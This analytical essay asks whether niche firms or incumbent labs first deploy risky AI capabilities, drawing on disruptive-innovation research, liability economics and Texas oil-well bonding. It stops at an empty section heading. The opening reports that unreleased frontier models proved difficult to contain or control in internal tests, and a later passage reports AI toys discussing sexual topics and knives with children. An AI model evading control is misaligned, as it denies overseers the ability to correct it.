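# Where risky AI capabilities are deployed first, and where to monitor them

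## The question and the terms it needs

In late 2026, the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have models much more capable than the ones they sell. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. According to them, many employees no longer believe their employers can safely release the strongest internal models, which have proved difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this. Others want the companies to stop training new models, and there is also debate about keeping future models for internal use only. The accounts are anonymous, but the companies' replies are consistent with them. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements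 could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even to its own detriment.

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as cloning a voice or finding flaws in software. If the laboratories that first develop a capability decline to sell it, rivals still train similar models and people still want it. The question is who supplies those people.

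People often guess that a small actor will be the first to release a risky AI capability to the public, and will do so in a niche, meaning a low-end, new, informal or weakly regulated market that incumbents do not serve. Incumbents are established companies with customers, assets and a reputation to lose, and in AI they now include the leading laboratories. The guess has a respected precedent in Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, in which entrants start out in markets that incumbents ignore.

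But when one supplier withdraws, its replacement may be just as large. In early 2026, Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's terms, and the department cut its use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Hours later, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

Anthropic raised a version of the same worry in the 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for dangerous capabilities. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and added that this had not yet happened. The rivals in that passage are other developers with the money to train their own models. A two-person firm that buys access to a model is a different sort of rival, and we can learn little about one from evidence about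 the other.

### From developer to user

Few AI products come from a single company. A developer trains the model. A host, often a cloud company and sometimes the developer itself, runs the model on its computers and rents out access. A deployer uses that access to build a product and offers it to users. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation "upstream" of another when it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work; the organisation receiving them is "downstream". In one entry in the paper's data, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reaches OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud.

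Cen and colleagues started their map with 36 model providers, ran automated searches month by month, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents. The resulting map includes about 9,700 organisations. They describe a chain in which a few actors at the top control the resources, while use and risk spread quickly at the bottom. Coverage is best around the large model providers and thinnest at the bottom of the chain. Only 4,520 organisations remain after the researchers filter out those that appear rarely, and the map omits small deployers that nobody writes about in English.

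A hypothetical product shows how oversight can fail in such a chain. Suppose two founders sell MorningCall, a service that phones elderly customers every day, chats in a warm voice and reminds them to take their pills. The developer of the underlying model spent months testing whether it would help with weapons or cyberattacks, and runs filters on every request. The host checks that the founders pay their bills. The founders have written a page of instructions for the model, given it a memory of earlier calls and tried it on their own parents. In the fourth month, a customer mentions that he has been doubling a dose because the voice seemed to agree that he should. The developer's filters let the conversation through because it is a polite exchange about tablets, with nothing to show that the speaker is 84 and takes blood thinners. The founders know both facts but do not read the transcripts.

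Developers therefore face serious oversight, but it is aimed at other dangers, and there is almost none at the link in the supply chain where somebody could have recognised this one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on AI as "normal technology" argues that whether a capability is harmful depends on context, which the model often lacks. Companies further down the chain can also lack information from those above them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the last organisation in the chain may be unaware of the risks it has to manage. Companies upstream keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality; they may not realise that they have created a risk; and some risks arise only when one company's technology is combined with another's, so they first appear in use. Ordinary defects also spread down the chain. In an example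 from *AI Supply Chains* (2025), a health-app maker takes another organisation's language model and trains it further. If the two communicate poorly, a flaw in the original model can pass into the app and many other products.

A case similar to MorningCall has already happened with a teddy bear. The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested four toys with AI chatbots for *Trouble in Toyland* (2025) and found that some would talk in depth about sexually explicit topics or advise a child on where to find matches and knives. One of these was Kumma, a bear from the Singapore firm FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. According to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), OpenAI, the upstream developer, suspended FoloToy for violating its policies after PIRG, which was outside the supply chain, had reported the toy.

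PIRG then tried to sign up as a developer of such products. According to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. On three of the platforms, the testers built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

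The bear is a single case, and nobody has properly measured how often oversight lapses in this way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a survey. It gathers public information on 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Nearly all relied on one of three model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini). The researchers found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. The large AI companies reported the most, while platforms on which business customers assemble their own agents tended to leave the guardrails to those customers. These findings are suggestive, but a company that publishes no results may still have run tests. The index also includes only products with a big following or a significant company behind them,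 so it leaves out the smallest deployers, such as MorningCall.

### What "first" can mean

The question of who deploys a capability first could refer to at least three dates. A company *has* a capability once it holds a model that can do the task in question. It *deploys* the capability when it puts it into real use, by customers or by its own staff. It deploys *without safeguards* when it leaves out the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that limit harmful use.

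A model can be in use inside its developer long before its public launch. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it (Pistillo, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025), so dating OpenAI's deployment from the public launch may put it half a year late. Some models have no public launch. In August 2026, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and for generating data, and which it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Different abilities of a single model can also have different release dates. When OpenAI announced a broad release of its Astra model, it said it would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

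Lawyers have the same difficulty deciding whether internal use counts as deployment. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes "placing on the market" from "putting into service", and defines the latter to include supplying a system for one's own use. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, read this definition as covering a company's internal use of its models. Pistillo gives arguments on both sides and leaves the question open. The original text of New York's RAISE bill on frontier models, which legislators later amended, defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use, with exceptions for purposes such as training.

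If a company's own use counts, the laboratory that trains a model will nearly always come first, because nobody else has the model yet. One exception is capabilities that exist only downstream. The model behind MorningCall, for example, had four months of contact with an old man only after two founders arranged it. Downloadable models are another exception, since the public may get them almost as soon as the developer's staff do. For most of what the laboratories are now holding back, it is more interesting to ask who first offers the capability to customers and who first offers it without safeguards. A laboratory might start selling a voice tool with identity checks in March, and a hobbyist might post a copy without them in June. A regulator worried about fraud will care more about the hobbyist's release.

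### Three claims and what would count against them

The thought that risky AI starts out in niches contains three separate claims.

- Ordering claim: niche deployers put risky capabilities into use before incumbents do.
- Harm-rate claim: harm per user is higher in niches than in mainstream products.
- Early-warning claim: harms that appear in niches foreshadow harms that later reach mainstream products.

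Deployment dates can refute the ordering claim. The fair test is to choose a set of capabilities before looking at how each one turned out, then find the earliest deployment of each by an incumbent and by anyone else, using the same definition of "deployment" for both. If incumbents came first about as often as niche firms did, or more often, the claim fails as a generalisation. A single case like the Pentagon contract doesn't refute it, but does weaken the inference that a small company will do what a large one refused to do. Large companies announce their launches and hobbyists mostly don't, so an incumbent's apparent lead of a few weeks means very little, though this difference in reporting would be unlikely to explain a lead of a year.

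Harm per user is the amount of harm divided by the number of users, and usually at least one of those figures is missing. Suppose a niche app with 20,000 users causes 40 serious injuries in a year, while a mainstream chatbot with 500 million users causes 50,000. The rates are 2 per 1,000 and 0.1 per 1,000, so the app is twenty times as dangerous per user, but the chatbot causes 1,250 times as many injuries. Even a long list of alarming incidents cannot support the harm-rate claim without user counts.

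An equal or lower rate of harm in niches, among comparable users, would count against the claim. The users must be comparable because an app that attracts people in crisis will show a high rate even if the product is not at fault. Measuring the rate also requires tracing each harm to a product. The Knight essay contrasts transport, where this is fairly straightforward, with social media, where it is extremely hard and the research remains contested. Harm that builds up over months of conversation with a chatbot looks much more like the social media case.

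The early-warning claim depends on the order in which harms appear, rather than the order of deployments. It would count against the claim if harms kept reaching mainstream products with no earlier niche case, because a regulator who watches niches would miss them. It would also count against the claim if niche harms rarely spread, because the regulator would raise many false alarms, or if the lead time were too short for anyone to act. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined are built on three model families, so a fault that surfaces in a tiny app may well be present in mainstream products too, which makes a warning plausible. But a single model update could also make a fault surface everywhere at once, with no warning.

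None of the three claims implies another. If an incumbent launches a capability with good safeguards and a dozen niche imitators follow without any, the niche has the higher harm rate even though it came second. Hobbyists can also be the first to deploy a capability, stay few and careful, and harm nobody.

The claims also affect different decisions, and the ordering claim matters for whom to regulate. New York's amended RAISE Act imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not "frontier developers" under it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. If niche firms are the first to offer risky capabilities to customers, a law like this reaches them only indirectly, through their suppliers.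 If the laboratories come first, it targets roughly the right companies, provided it also covers what they do with models they never sell.

The harm-rate claim is about where the rate of harm is highest, and so where an inspector is most likely to find a problem by examining one more product or interviewing one more user. It does not establish where most of the injured people are, as the made-up numbers show. The early-warning claim is about where to look early. A regulator could have good reason to watch a niche that has very few users and adopted the capability late, if the harms there tend to appear in mainstream products a year later.

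## Disruptive innovation and how well its evidence holds

The theory of disruptive innovation grew out of research on hard disk drives, an industry in which companies rose and failed within a few years. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) built a database of every drive model introduced by any company in the world between 1975 and 1994, and traced which companies led with each new technology.

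In every case Christensen examined, established companies led in developing technologies that gave their existing customers more of what they already wanted. He calls these sustaining innovations. One was a better recording head for disk drives, on which IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million. About sixty companies entered the disk drive industry between 1982 and 1986, and the four that tried to start with the new heads all failed.

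Newcomers led when the new product was worse by the standards of existing customers. In the mid-1970s, nearly all drives used 14-inch disks and went into mainframes. The capacity of the average new drive rose by 22 percent a year, faster than the 15 percent annual rise in the capacity that a typical mainframe used. Between 1978 and 1980, several newcomers brought out 8-inch drives that held 10 to 40 megabytes. Mainframe makers wanted 300 to 400 megabytes and had no interest in them. The newcomers sold instead to makers of minicomputers, desk-side machines for which a 14-inch drive was too big and expensive.

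The 8-inch drives then improved by more than 40 percent a year, and by the mid-1980s they were good enough for the cheaper mainframes. Two-thirds of the 14-inch makers never introduced an 8-inch model, and the rest were about two years late. All the 14-inch makers eventually left the industry.

They had known how to build the smaller drives, and so had Seagate, which made 5.25-inch drives, the next size down. In early 1985, Seagate showed working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive to its customers, who made desktop computers. They wanted 40 to 60 megabytes, but the prototypes held 20. Seagate's executives cancelled the program because they expected more revenue from their existing line. By the time Seagate shipped a 3.5-inch drive in early 1988, the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth of 3.5-inch drives.

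Christensen, Raynor and McDonald later restated the theory in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), which describes two markets where disruption can start. A low-end entrant offers a "good enough" product to customers who are paying for more than they need, as discount retailers did. A new-market entrant sells to people who had gone without the product. Xerox, for example, built photocopiers for large corporations, and school librarians made do with carbon paper until other companies introduced personal copiers in the late 1970s. Christensen and his coauthors don't count a company that starts elsewhere as disruptive, however much upheaval it causes. They exclude Uber because it started in San Francisco, a city well served by taxis, with people who already took them.

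### Testing the theory on its own examples

Christensen derived his theory from disk drives, so they cannot also be used to test it. His co-author Michael Raynor also separates building a theory from testing it in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*, where he accuses the historian Jill Lepore, a critic of the theory, of misunderstanding the difference between the methods for each.

In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, King and Baatartogtokh (2015) tested the theory on the 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor had offered as examples in two books. They surveyed and interviewed one or more experts on each case, and did not mention disruption until the end of the conversation. The survey covered four elements of the theory.

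| Element | Cases that fit, of 77 | A case that did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 | Local butchers, before centralised meatpacking, had used the same tools for decades |
| The improvements overshot what customers needed | 17 | Surgery, before endoscopy, was hardly too safe for its patients |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 | Post offices lacked the skills and the freedom to compete with email |
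| Incumbents floundered | 48 | Department stores carried on alongside catalogue sales |

Only seven cases had all four elements, among them Amazon and Salesforce. If the elements were independent, the frequency of each element would produce four or five full matches by chance. The scoring also favoured the theory. King and Baatartogtokh counted an element as present when experts on a case disagreed, and they counted a company as having "floundered" if it lost significant market share, even if it survived.

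The journal later printed responses by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, of IE Business School, objected that the theory has more than four elements, that more than 40 earlier articles had already tested or challenged it, and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. The small number of experts is some reason to doubt any single case, since one historian's opinion may have decided it. It is less reason to doubt the total of seven, since the experts would have had to make dozens of mistakes in the same direction for the true total to be anywhere near 77.

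Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, was more sympathetic to the theory and made a better objection in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*. He treats the first element as a condition for using the theory. A case in which incumbents were not improving anything is not evidence about well-run companies that fail, so he would drop 24 of the 77 cases. He would also ignore overshoot, the element that alone rules out 60 cases. He calls it a "side-show" because a company can serve its current customers perfectly and still be in trouble. But he would replace floundering with something much closer to outright failure, which would make the theory harder to confirm.

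Baatartogtokh replied under the post that overshoot is essential because it explains why there are neglected customers for a newcomer to win. That is right for low-end entry, but Gans's argument is stronger for new-market entry. Minicomputer makers bought 8-inch drives because they were small, regardless of whether mainframe owners had more storage than they could use.

King (2017) later concluded in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* that disruption as Christensen describes it sometimes happens, but that the conditions for it are rare. Even the definition remains unsettled, and Konno (2026) proposed another after reviewing 149 documents on the subject.

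### Who came first

The survey counts against the claim that incumbents usually lose, and against Christensen's explanation of why. It does not test who sold the new product first, because none of the four elements concerns it. The 77 cases could not have settled that question anyway, since Christensen and Raynor chose them as examples of incumbents facing a disruptive rival.

There is some evidence on order from automatic speech recognition. Gans (2016), in *The Other Disruption*, describes his study with Matt Marx and David Hsu of more than 50 years of start-up strategies in that industry. Newcomers introduced most of the innovations that fit Christensen's definition, but they typically went on to cooperate with incumbents or sell themselves to one. Vlingo, for instance, launched a mobile app in 2010 that let people speak naturally instead of choosing from set phrases. At first it was less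 accurate than older products. Vlingo had always wanted to license the technology to phone companies, and competed with them only until customers had shown that they liked it. Among newcomers that started out as competitors, those with disruptive technologies were four times as likely as the others to switch to cooperation.

Incumbents sometimes go first and still lose. Kasper Instruments, which had half the market for one kind of chip-making machine, launched an improved design in 1973. Chip makers rejected it, and the design took off only when Canon brought out a better version in the late 1970s. The same can happen to newcomers. In 1989, a newcomer called Prairietek announced the first 2.5-inch disk drive. Conner, an established maker, had 95 percent of the market by the end of 1990, and Prairietek went bankrupt a year later. Christensen counts the drive as a sustaining innovation, because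 makers of portable computers were already asking for smaller drives, and he counts the established companies as its leaders. They did win the market, but the ordering claim depends on who went first, and that was Prairietek.

Newcomers can also be first just because there are so many of them. King and Baatartogtokh found that in at least 30 percent of the 77 cases, new infrastructure or a changing population had set off a "gold rush", which incumbents joined as readily as anyone else. Suppose five incumbents and 500 start-ups each try one idea, all starting at the same time and with the same chance of success. A start-up will succeed first about 99 percent of the time.

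### Why incumbents were late

Christensen attributes the delay in disk drives to companies listening to their best customers, who did not want the new product. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), the economist Mitsuru Igami looks for the explanation in the companies' profits and weighs three forces. Cannibalization makes an incumbent slower, because sales of its new product partly replace sales of its old one, while a newcomer has no old sales to lose. Preemption makes an incumbent faster, because launching early discourages rivals. A difference between incumbents and newcomers in the cost of adopting the new technology could make an incumbent either slower or faster.

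Igami modeled the industry's move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. In each year of the model, incumbents decide whether to leave the market, carry on as before or pay a one-off cost to add the new drive, and potential entrants decide whether to enter. Igami estimated the costs that best fit the real companies' decisions, then simulated the industry with one force removed at a time. Cannibalization explained at least 57 percent of the gap between incumbents and entrants.

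An earlier draft, Igami (2013), has somewhat different estimates but breaks the gap down in more detail. In the early years, the share of entrants that had adopted the new drive was on average 10.3 percentage points higher than the share of incumbents.

| Simulated industry | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| As estimated | 10.3 |
| Without cannibalization | 5.3 |
| Without preemption | 16.5 |
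| With equal adoption costs | 51.7 |

The figure in the last row is so large because incumbents had a big cost advantage. Adopting the new drive cost them less than half what it cost an entrant, although the entrant's figure also includes the cost of entering the industry. Incumbents were therefore late even though they were better placed to adopt the drive, and some of their apparent bureaucratic inertia may have been a sensible reluctance to compete with their own products.

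Christensen had doubted this explanation. He pointed out that 3.5-inch drives first sold well in portable computers, where Seagate had no sales to lose. Igami studied desktop computers, where the two sizes competed directly, so both may be right about their own part of the market. Igami also inferred motives from what companies did, whereas Christensen interviewed executives, and neither method reliably shows why a board rejected the new drives.

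### Neglect and restraint

Christensen's theory explains why companies neglect a technology, but the worry about risky AI is mainly about what happens when companies deliberately hold one back. Seagate shelved its 3.5-inch drive because its customers were not interested, not because it feared the drive would hurt someone. An AI laboratory may decline to release a capability that it considers dangerous even if it expects plenty of customers, because it fears the harm itself or the lawsuits and bad press that would follow.

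A company that has neglected a niche enters once the niche starts to look profitable, as Seagate did in 1988. Profit alone is a much weaker reason to enter for a company that stayed out because it feared the risks, and growth in the niche may even confirm those fears if users are harmed there. Such a company will probably enter when it has safeguards it trusts, or when losing business to a less cautious rival seems worse than the risk.

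The replacement supplier may also be different. Incumbents neglect customers they do not much want, which leaves those customers to small companies. But a customer that one incumbent refuses on principle can be very attractive to another incumbent, as the Defense Department was to OpenAI.

When a laboratory withholds a capability because it is unusually powerful, small companies often cannot offer it either, since few others can build it yet. A two-person firm has to wait until someone else sells or publishes a model that has it. The disruptive disk drives, by contrast, were easy to make, mostly from standard parts in a simpler arrangement.

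The forces Igami studied also have different effects in AI. Cannibalization was the main cause of delay in disk drives, but a laboratory that added voice cloning to its assistant would be unlikely to lose sales of the assistant, so it has little reason to wait. The incentive to preempt rivals seems strong among laboratories that race to launch first. This inference applies findings from one industry to a very different one, but it suggests that an AI incumbent will usually be early with a capability unless it fears the harm or doesn't think the market is worth pursuing.

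Frontier AI also fails Christensen's test for where a disruption starts. Christensen and colleagues argued that Tesla was not disruptive, because its first customers were willing to pay $70,000 or more for a car and established carmakers wanted those customers too. The companies that train the most capable models are among the best funded in the world, and they compete for demanding customers from the outset. Their models have much more in common with the $100 million recording heads than with small drives made from standard parts. In Christensen's own evidence, incumbents lead in innovations like those heads, so anyone who cites him to predict that a small company will be first with a frontier capability is misreading his theory.

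The Clayton Christensen Institute has applied the theory to AI in another way. In *Why AI is different and what disruptive innovation theory predicts*, Ojomo (2025) expects tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini to begin with narrow, assistive tasks, improve, and eventually displace established ways of working across many industries. Ojomo treats the AI tools as the newcomers and everyone whose work they might take over as the incumbents. Ojomo may well be right, but this prediction does not help us guess whether Google or a start-up will be first to sell a particular capability.

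The theory fits better further down the supply chain, among companies that build products on other people's models. A laboratory might leave the business of phoning elderly people about their pills to the founders of MorningCall because the market is too small to be worth entering, even if the risk doesn't worry it. Companion apps are another plausible case, as a new-market entry.

The theory holds up best on where new products enter a market. A product that mainstream customers do not want, or that incumbents do not think worth selling, tends to start in a niche, where a newcomer usually sells it. Even this finding rests mostly on evidence from disk drives and speech recognition, two industries in which newcomers could build the product themselves.

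Whether the incumbent loses is a separate question, and Christensen softened his position on it. In his 1997 book, he wrote that companies with disruptive technologies would "always" improve and eventually take over the older markets. By 2015, he and his colleagues were writing that "success is not built into the definition of disruption". A regulator who wants to find harms early does not need to predict whether the incumbent will lose. If an incumbent buys the newcomer, as often happened in speech recognition, the product may reach the mainstream sooner than if the two had competed.

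The 1.8-inch disk drive illustrates the difference. By 1995, newcomers had 98 percent of the market for it, and Christensen and a colleague had warned the makers of larger drives that they risked displacement. King and Baatartogtokh recount that the larger drives instead went on to dominate the industry and the 1.8-inch drive went out of production. Although the prediction about who would win was wrong, a dangerous fault in the 1.8-inch drives would probably have harmed heart patients first, because the largest early market for the drives was portable heart monitors. An inspector who visited only computer makers would have missed the fault.

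## Why large firms hold back and who deploys instead

A company deciding whether to release a risky capability weighs what it would earn against what it might lose. Economists have studied both in other industries, and their results can be combined into a simple rule for who releases a risky capability and who holds back.

### Profit the incumbent already has

The cannibalization that slowed the disk drive makers is an example of a more general result, which economists now call the replacement effect. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an independent inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. The monopolist gains only the difference between its new profit and its old one, whereas the inventor has no old profit to give up.

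Arrow's proof covers inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. Suppose a product costs $60 to make, and buyers would take 100 units if it were free and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. A monopolist earns the most by selling 20 units at $80, for a profit of $400. In a competitive industry, the price falls to $60 and nobody makes a profit.

| The invention cuts the unit cost from $60 to | Monopolist gains | Independent inventor gains |
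|---|---|---|
| $50 | $225 | $400 |
| $10 | $1,625 | $2,025 |

The bigger invention raises the monopolist's profit from $400 to $2,025, a gain of $1,625. The inventor can collect the full $2,025 by charging a royalty of $45 a unit. The inventor therefore gains $400 more than the monopolist, which is the profit the monopolist was already making. With the smaller invention, the inventor can't charge a royalty above $10 a unit, because firms would keep using the old method, but the inventor still gains more than the monopolist.

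The same arithmetic applies to MorningCall, the two founders' hypothetical service that phones elderly people about their pills. Suppose a care company earns $1.5 million a year from nurses who make such calls. An AI caller would earn it $2 million a year but replace the nurses' service, so the company would gain only $500,000. The founders would gain the full $2 million because they have no existing service to lose.

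Arrow assumed, however, that only the monopolist could invent. If MorningCall will take the customers anyway, the care company will lose its $1.5 million whatever it does, so launching first is worth the full $2 million to it too. The result can also reverse when the invention is a new product rather than a cheaper way to make an old one. *Product Innovation Incentives* presents a model in which a monopolist gains more from a new product than an entrant that must compete with the seller of the old one would, provided the new product is better. AI laboratories have rivals and keep launching better products, so the replacement effect alone is a weak reason to expect restraint from them.

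### Liability that stops at a firm's assets

Large firms have more to lose than small ones. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed "judgment-proof" people and firms, meaning those with too few assets to pay for the harm they may cause. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only the $30,000, so they have no more financial reason to avoid that harm than to avoid $30,000 of harm.

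In Shavell's model, a firm can make an accident less likely by spending on care. A firm that can pay for the accident keeps adding care until another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected harm. A poorer firm counts only the assets it stands to lose, so it takes less care, and below a certain level of wealth it takes none. It also enters dangerous businesses too readily, because it compares the benefit with the probability of an accident times its assets, while the expected cost to society is that probability times the whole harm.

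How much this matters depends on the legal rule. Suppose an accident would do $1 million of harm, and a $20,000 precaution would cut its probability from 10 to 5 percent. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $50,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, up to the value of its assets. The precaution therefore saves a small firm 5 percent of its assets on average, and only a firm with more than $400,000 will take it. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, so the precaution saves 10 percent of its assets, and any firm with more than $200,000 will take it. Negligence is better at making poor firms careful, but a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

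We can now write down a first version of the decision rule. Let G be the profit a firm would gain by deploying a capability, after subtracting any old profit it gives up. Let p be the probability that the deployment causes damage D, and let A be the firm's assets. A firm that cares only about its average financial result deploys if

G > p × min(D, A)

where min(D, A) is the smaller of the damage and the assets.

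Suppose a tool that clones any voice from a short recording would earn its supplier $2 million, but has a 1 percent chance of leading to $1 billion of fraud for which the supplier is liable. A company that could pay the full amount has an expected loss of $10 million, so it holds back, while a start-up with $5 million in assets can lose only those assets, so its expected loss is $50,000 and it deploys. With these made-up numbers, any firm with less than $200 million in assets would deploy. If the fraud happens after the start-up deploys, the victims bear the $995 million it can't pay.

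The example gives both firms the same profit, which favours the idea that small firms go first. But a large company can usually sell to more people. With a hundred times as many customers, it would earn $200 million from the voice tool, and its decision would depend on how the expected damage grows with the number of customers. If every customer adds equally to the fraud, the expected damage also rises a hundredfold, to $1 billion, and a company that could pay that much would still hold back. If the danger is instead that one criminal gang gets hold of the tool, the expected damage might stay at $10 million however many honest customers there are, in which case the large company would deploy.

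Large companies are also judgment-proof if the possible harm is big enough. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Likewise, a laboratory with $50 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe expects to lose $500 million, a twentieth of the expected harm. Liability would stop it from releasing a modestly profitable product but not a very profitable one. The difference in how strongly liability deters large and small firms is therefore greatest for medium-sized harms, which only a large firm could pay for.

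Safeguards also affect the decision. Suppose $1 million spent on identity checks and monitoring would cut the chance of the $1 billion fraud from 1 percent to 0.05 percent. The large company's expected loss would fall to $500,000, so it could buy the safeguards, launch the tool and still come out $500,000 ahead. The start-up would reduce its expected loss by only $47,500 for the same $1 million, so it launches without them. The two firms may well launch on the same day, but the start-up's tool would be 20 times as likely to lead to the fraud.

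### Reputation

A company can also lose business that no court takes from it. If R is the future profit it would lose because of a scandal, the rule becomes

G > p × (min(D, A) + R)

This term can deter a company even when legal liability barely does. Suppose the voice tool could cause only $1 million of damage, but the resulting scandal would cost a large company $1 billion in sales of its other products. The company's expected legal loss is $10,000 and its expected loss of business is $10 million, so it gives up the $2 million profit. A start-up with one product and no established reputation has much less to lose, and some founders may even welcome the attention.

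The formula should use separate probabilities for a scandal and a successful lawsuit, because a scandal does not require a court to find anyone liable and is therefore probably more likely. Adding A and R may also count some value twice, since a firm that goes bankrupt may lose its reputation too. The formula also leaves out conscience. Founders who would hate to see pensioners robbed might keep the tool to themselves even at an expected cost of $50,000, and many of the employees who want their laboratories to hold back are worried about more than the share price.

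### Evidence from hazardous industries

If the theory is right, dangerous work should move to firms that cannot pay for accidents. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this in work that can cause diseases years later. The delay gives a company time to move the dangerous task into a separate small firm, which may no longer exist when the victims fall ill. They ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules were changing, and linked the rule changes to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors.

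Sectors differ in many ways besides liability, though, and a later study found a different pattern. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) related unintended pollution releases to US states' liability laws. Strict liability made releases rarer and less severe overall. In states that had it, smaller firms were associated with more releases, which suggests that they may have specialised in the riskier processes. But the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. Together, the two studies make it plausible that small firms take on dangerous work when liability tightens, but leave it unclear whether new firms form to do it.

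The best evidence comes from Texas oil and gas, where a change in the law made it harder for firms to escape liabilities through bankruptcy. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to compare firms before and after the change. An abandoned well can leak into groundwater unless someone plugs it with cement, which costs thousands of dollars. A driller that went out of business could leave the job to the state. An earlier version of the study, in Boomhower (2015), *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, notes that Texas imposed $5.2 million in penalties on oil and gas firms in 2001 and 2002 and collected $1.7 million. The rest usually went unpaid because the company had closed and had no assets.

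In 2001, the legislature required every producer to post a bond, which would pay the state if the firm left a mess behind. Until then, most firms could pay a $100 annual fee instead. A firm with up to ten wells needed a $25,000 bond. Nearly all firms that posted a bond bought it from an insurer. Boomhower estimates that a safe operator with five wells might pay $330 a year and a risky one $2,475, perhaps with collateral on top. Each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first applied, and firms could not change it to delay the bond. Boomhower could therefore compare similar firms that came under the rule at different times.

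The exit rates in Boomhower's online appendix show which firms left. They cover firms that were producing before 1997, and each year runs from March to February.

| Firms by size | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, as the rule took effect | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
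| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The rule pushed about 5 to 7 percent of firms out of the industry. Among the smallest 80 percent of firms, those that stayed cut their output by about 5 percent. The number of unplugged wells left behind by firms that closed fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of the water protection rules fell by about 23 percent. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by about 69 percent.

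Something else could have caused these improvements, so Boomhower also compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana. The effect on exit was slightly larger in that comparison, at 7.5 percentage points, and the fall in blowouts was smaller, at 51 percent. The blowout figures are statewide totals, so they cannot show that small firms were responsible for the fall. Violations, however, can be split by firm size. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that they fell noticeably among small drillers and did not change meaningfully among large ones, while the small firms with the worst records left.

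Texas also provides some support for the harm-rate claim outside AI. Before the bond rule, the smallest firms together produced 20 percent of the state's oil and gas but accounted for 40 percent of blowouts and 95 percent of rule violations. Their blowout rate per barrel was therefore about 2.7 times that of larger firms. But small firms specialised in low-producing wells, so the gap per well would be smaller. The choice of exposure measure also matters for chatbots, because a companion app's users may spend far more hours in conversation than the average user of a general assistant.

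The Texas study supports the part of the decision rule about assets, because many small firms decided the business was no longer worth it when they had to bear more of the cost of their accidents. It is not evidence for or against the ordering claim, since small and large firms were all drilling with familiar technology. The effect is likely to be weaker in AI, because an inspector can find an unplugged well and look up who drilled it, but it is often hard to trace a fraud or a suicide to a particular model. If victims rarely win in court, liability does little to deter any firm, and the difference between large and small firms comes mainly from reputation.

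### Insurers back away from AI

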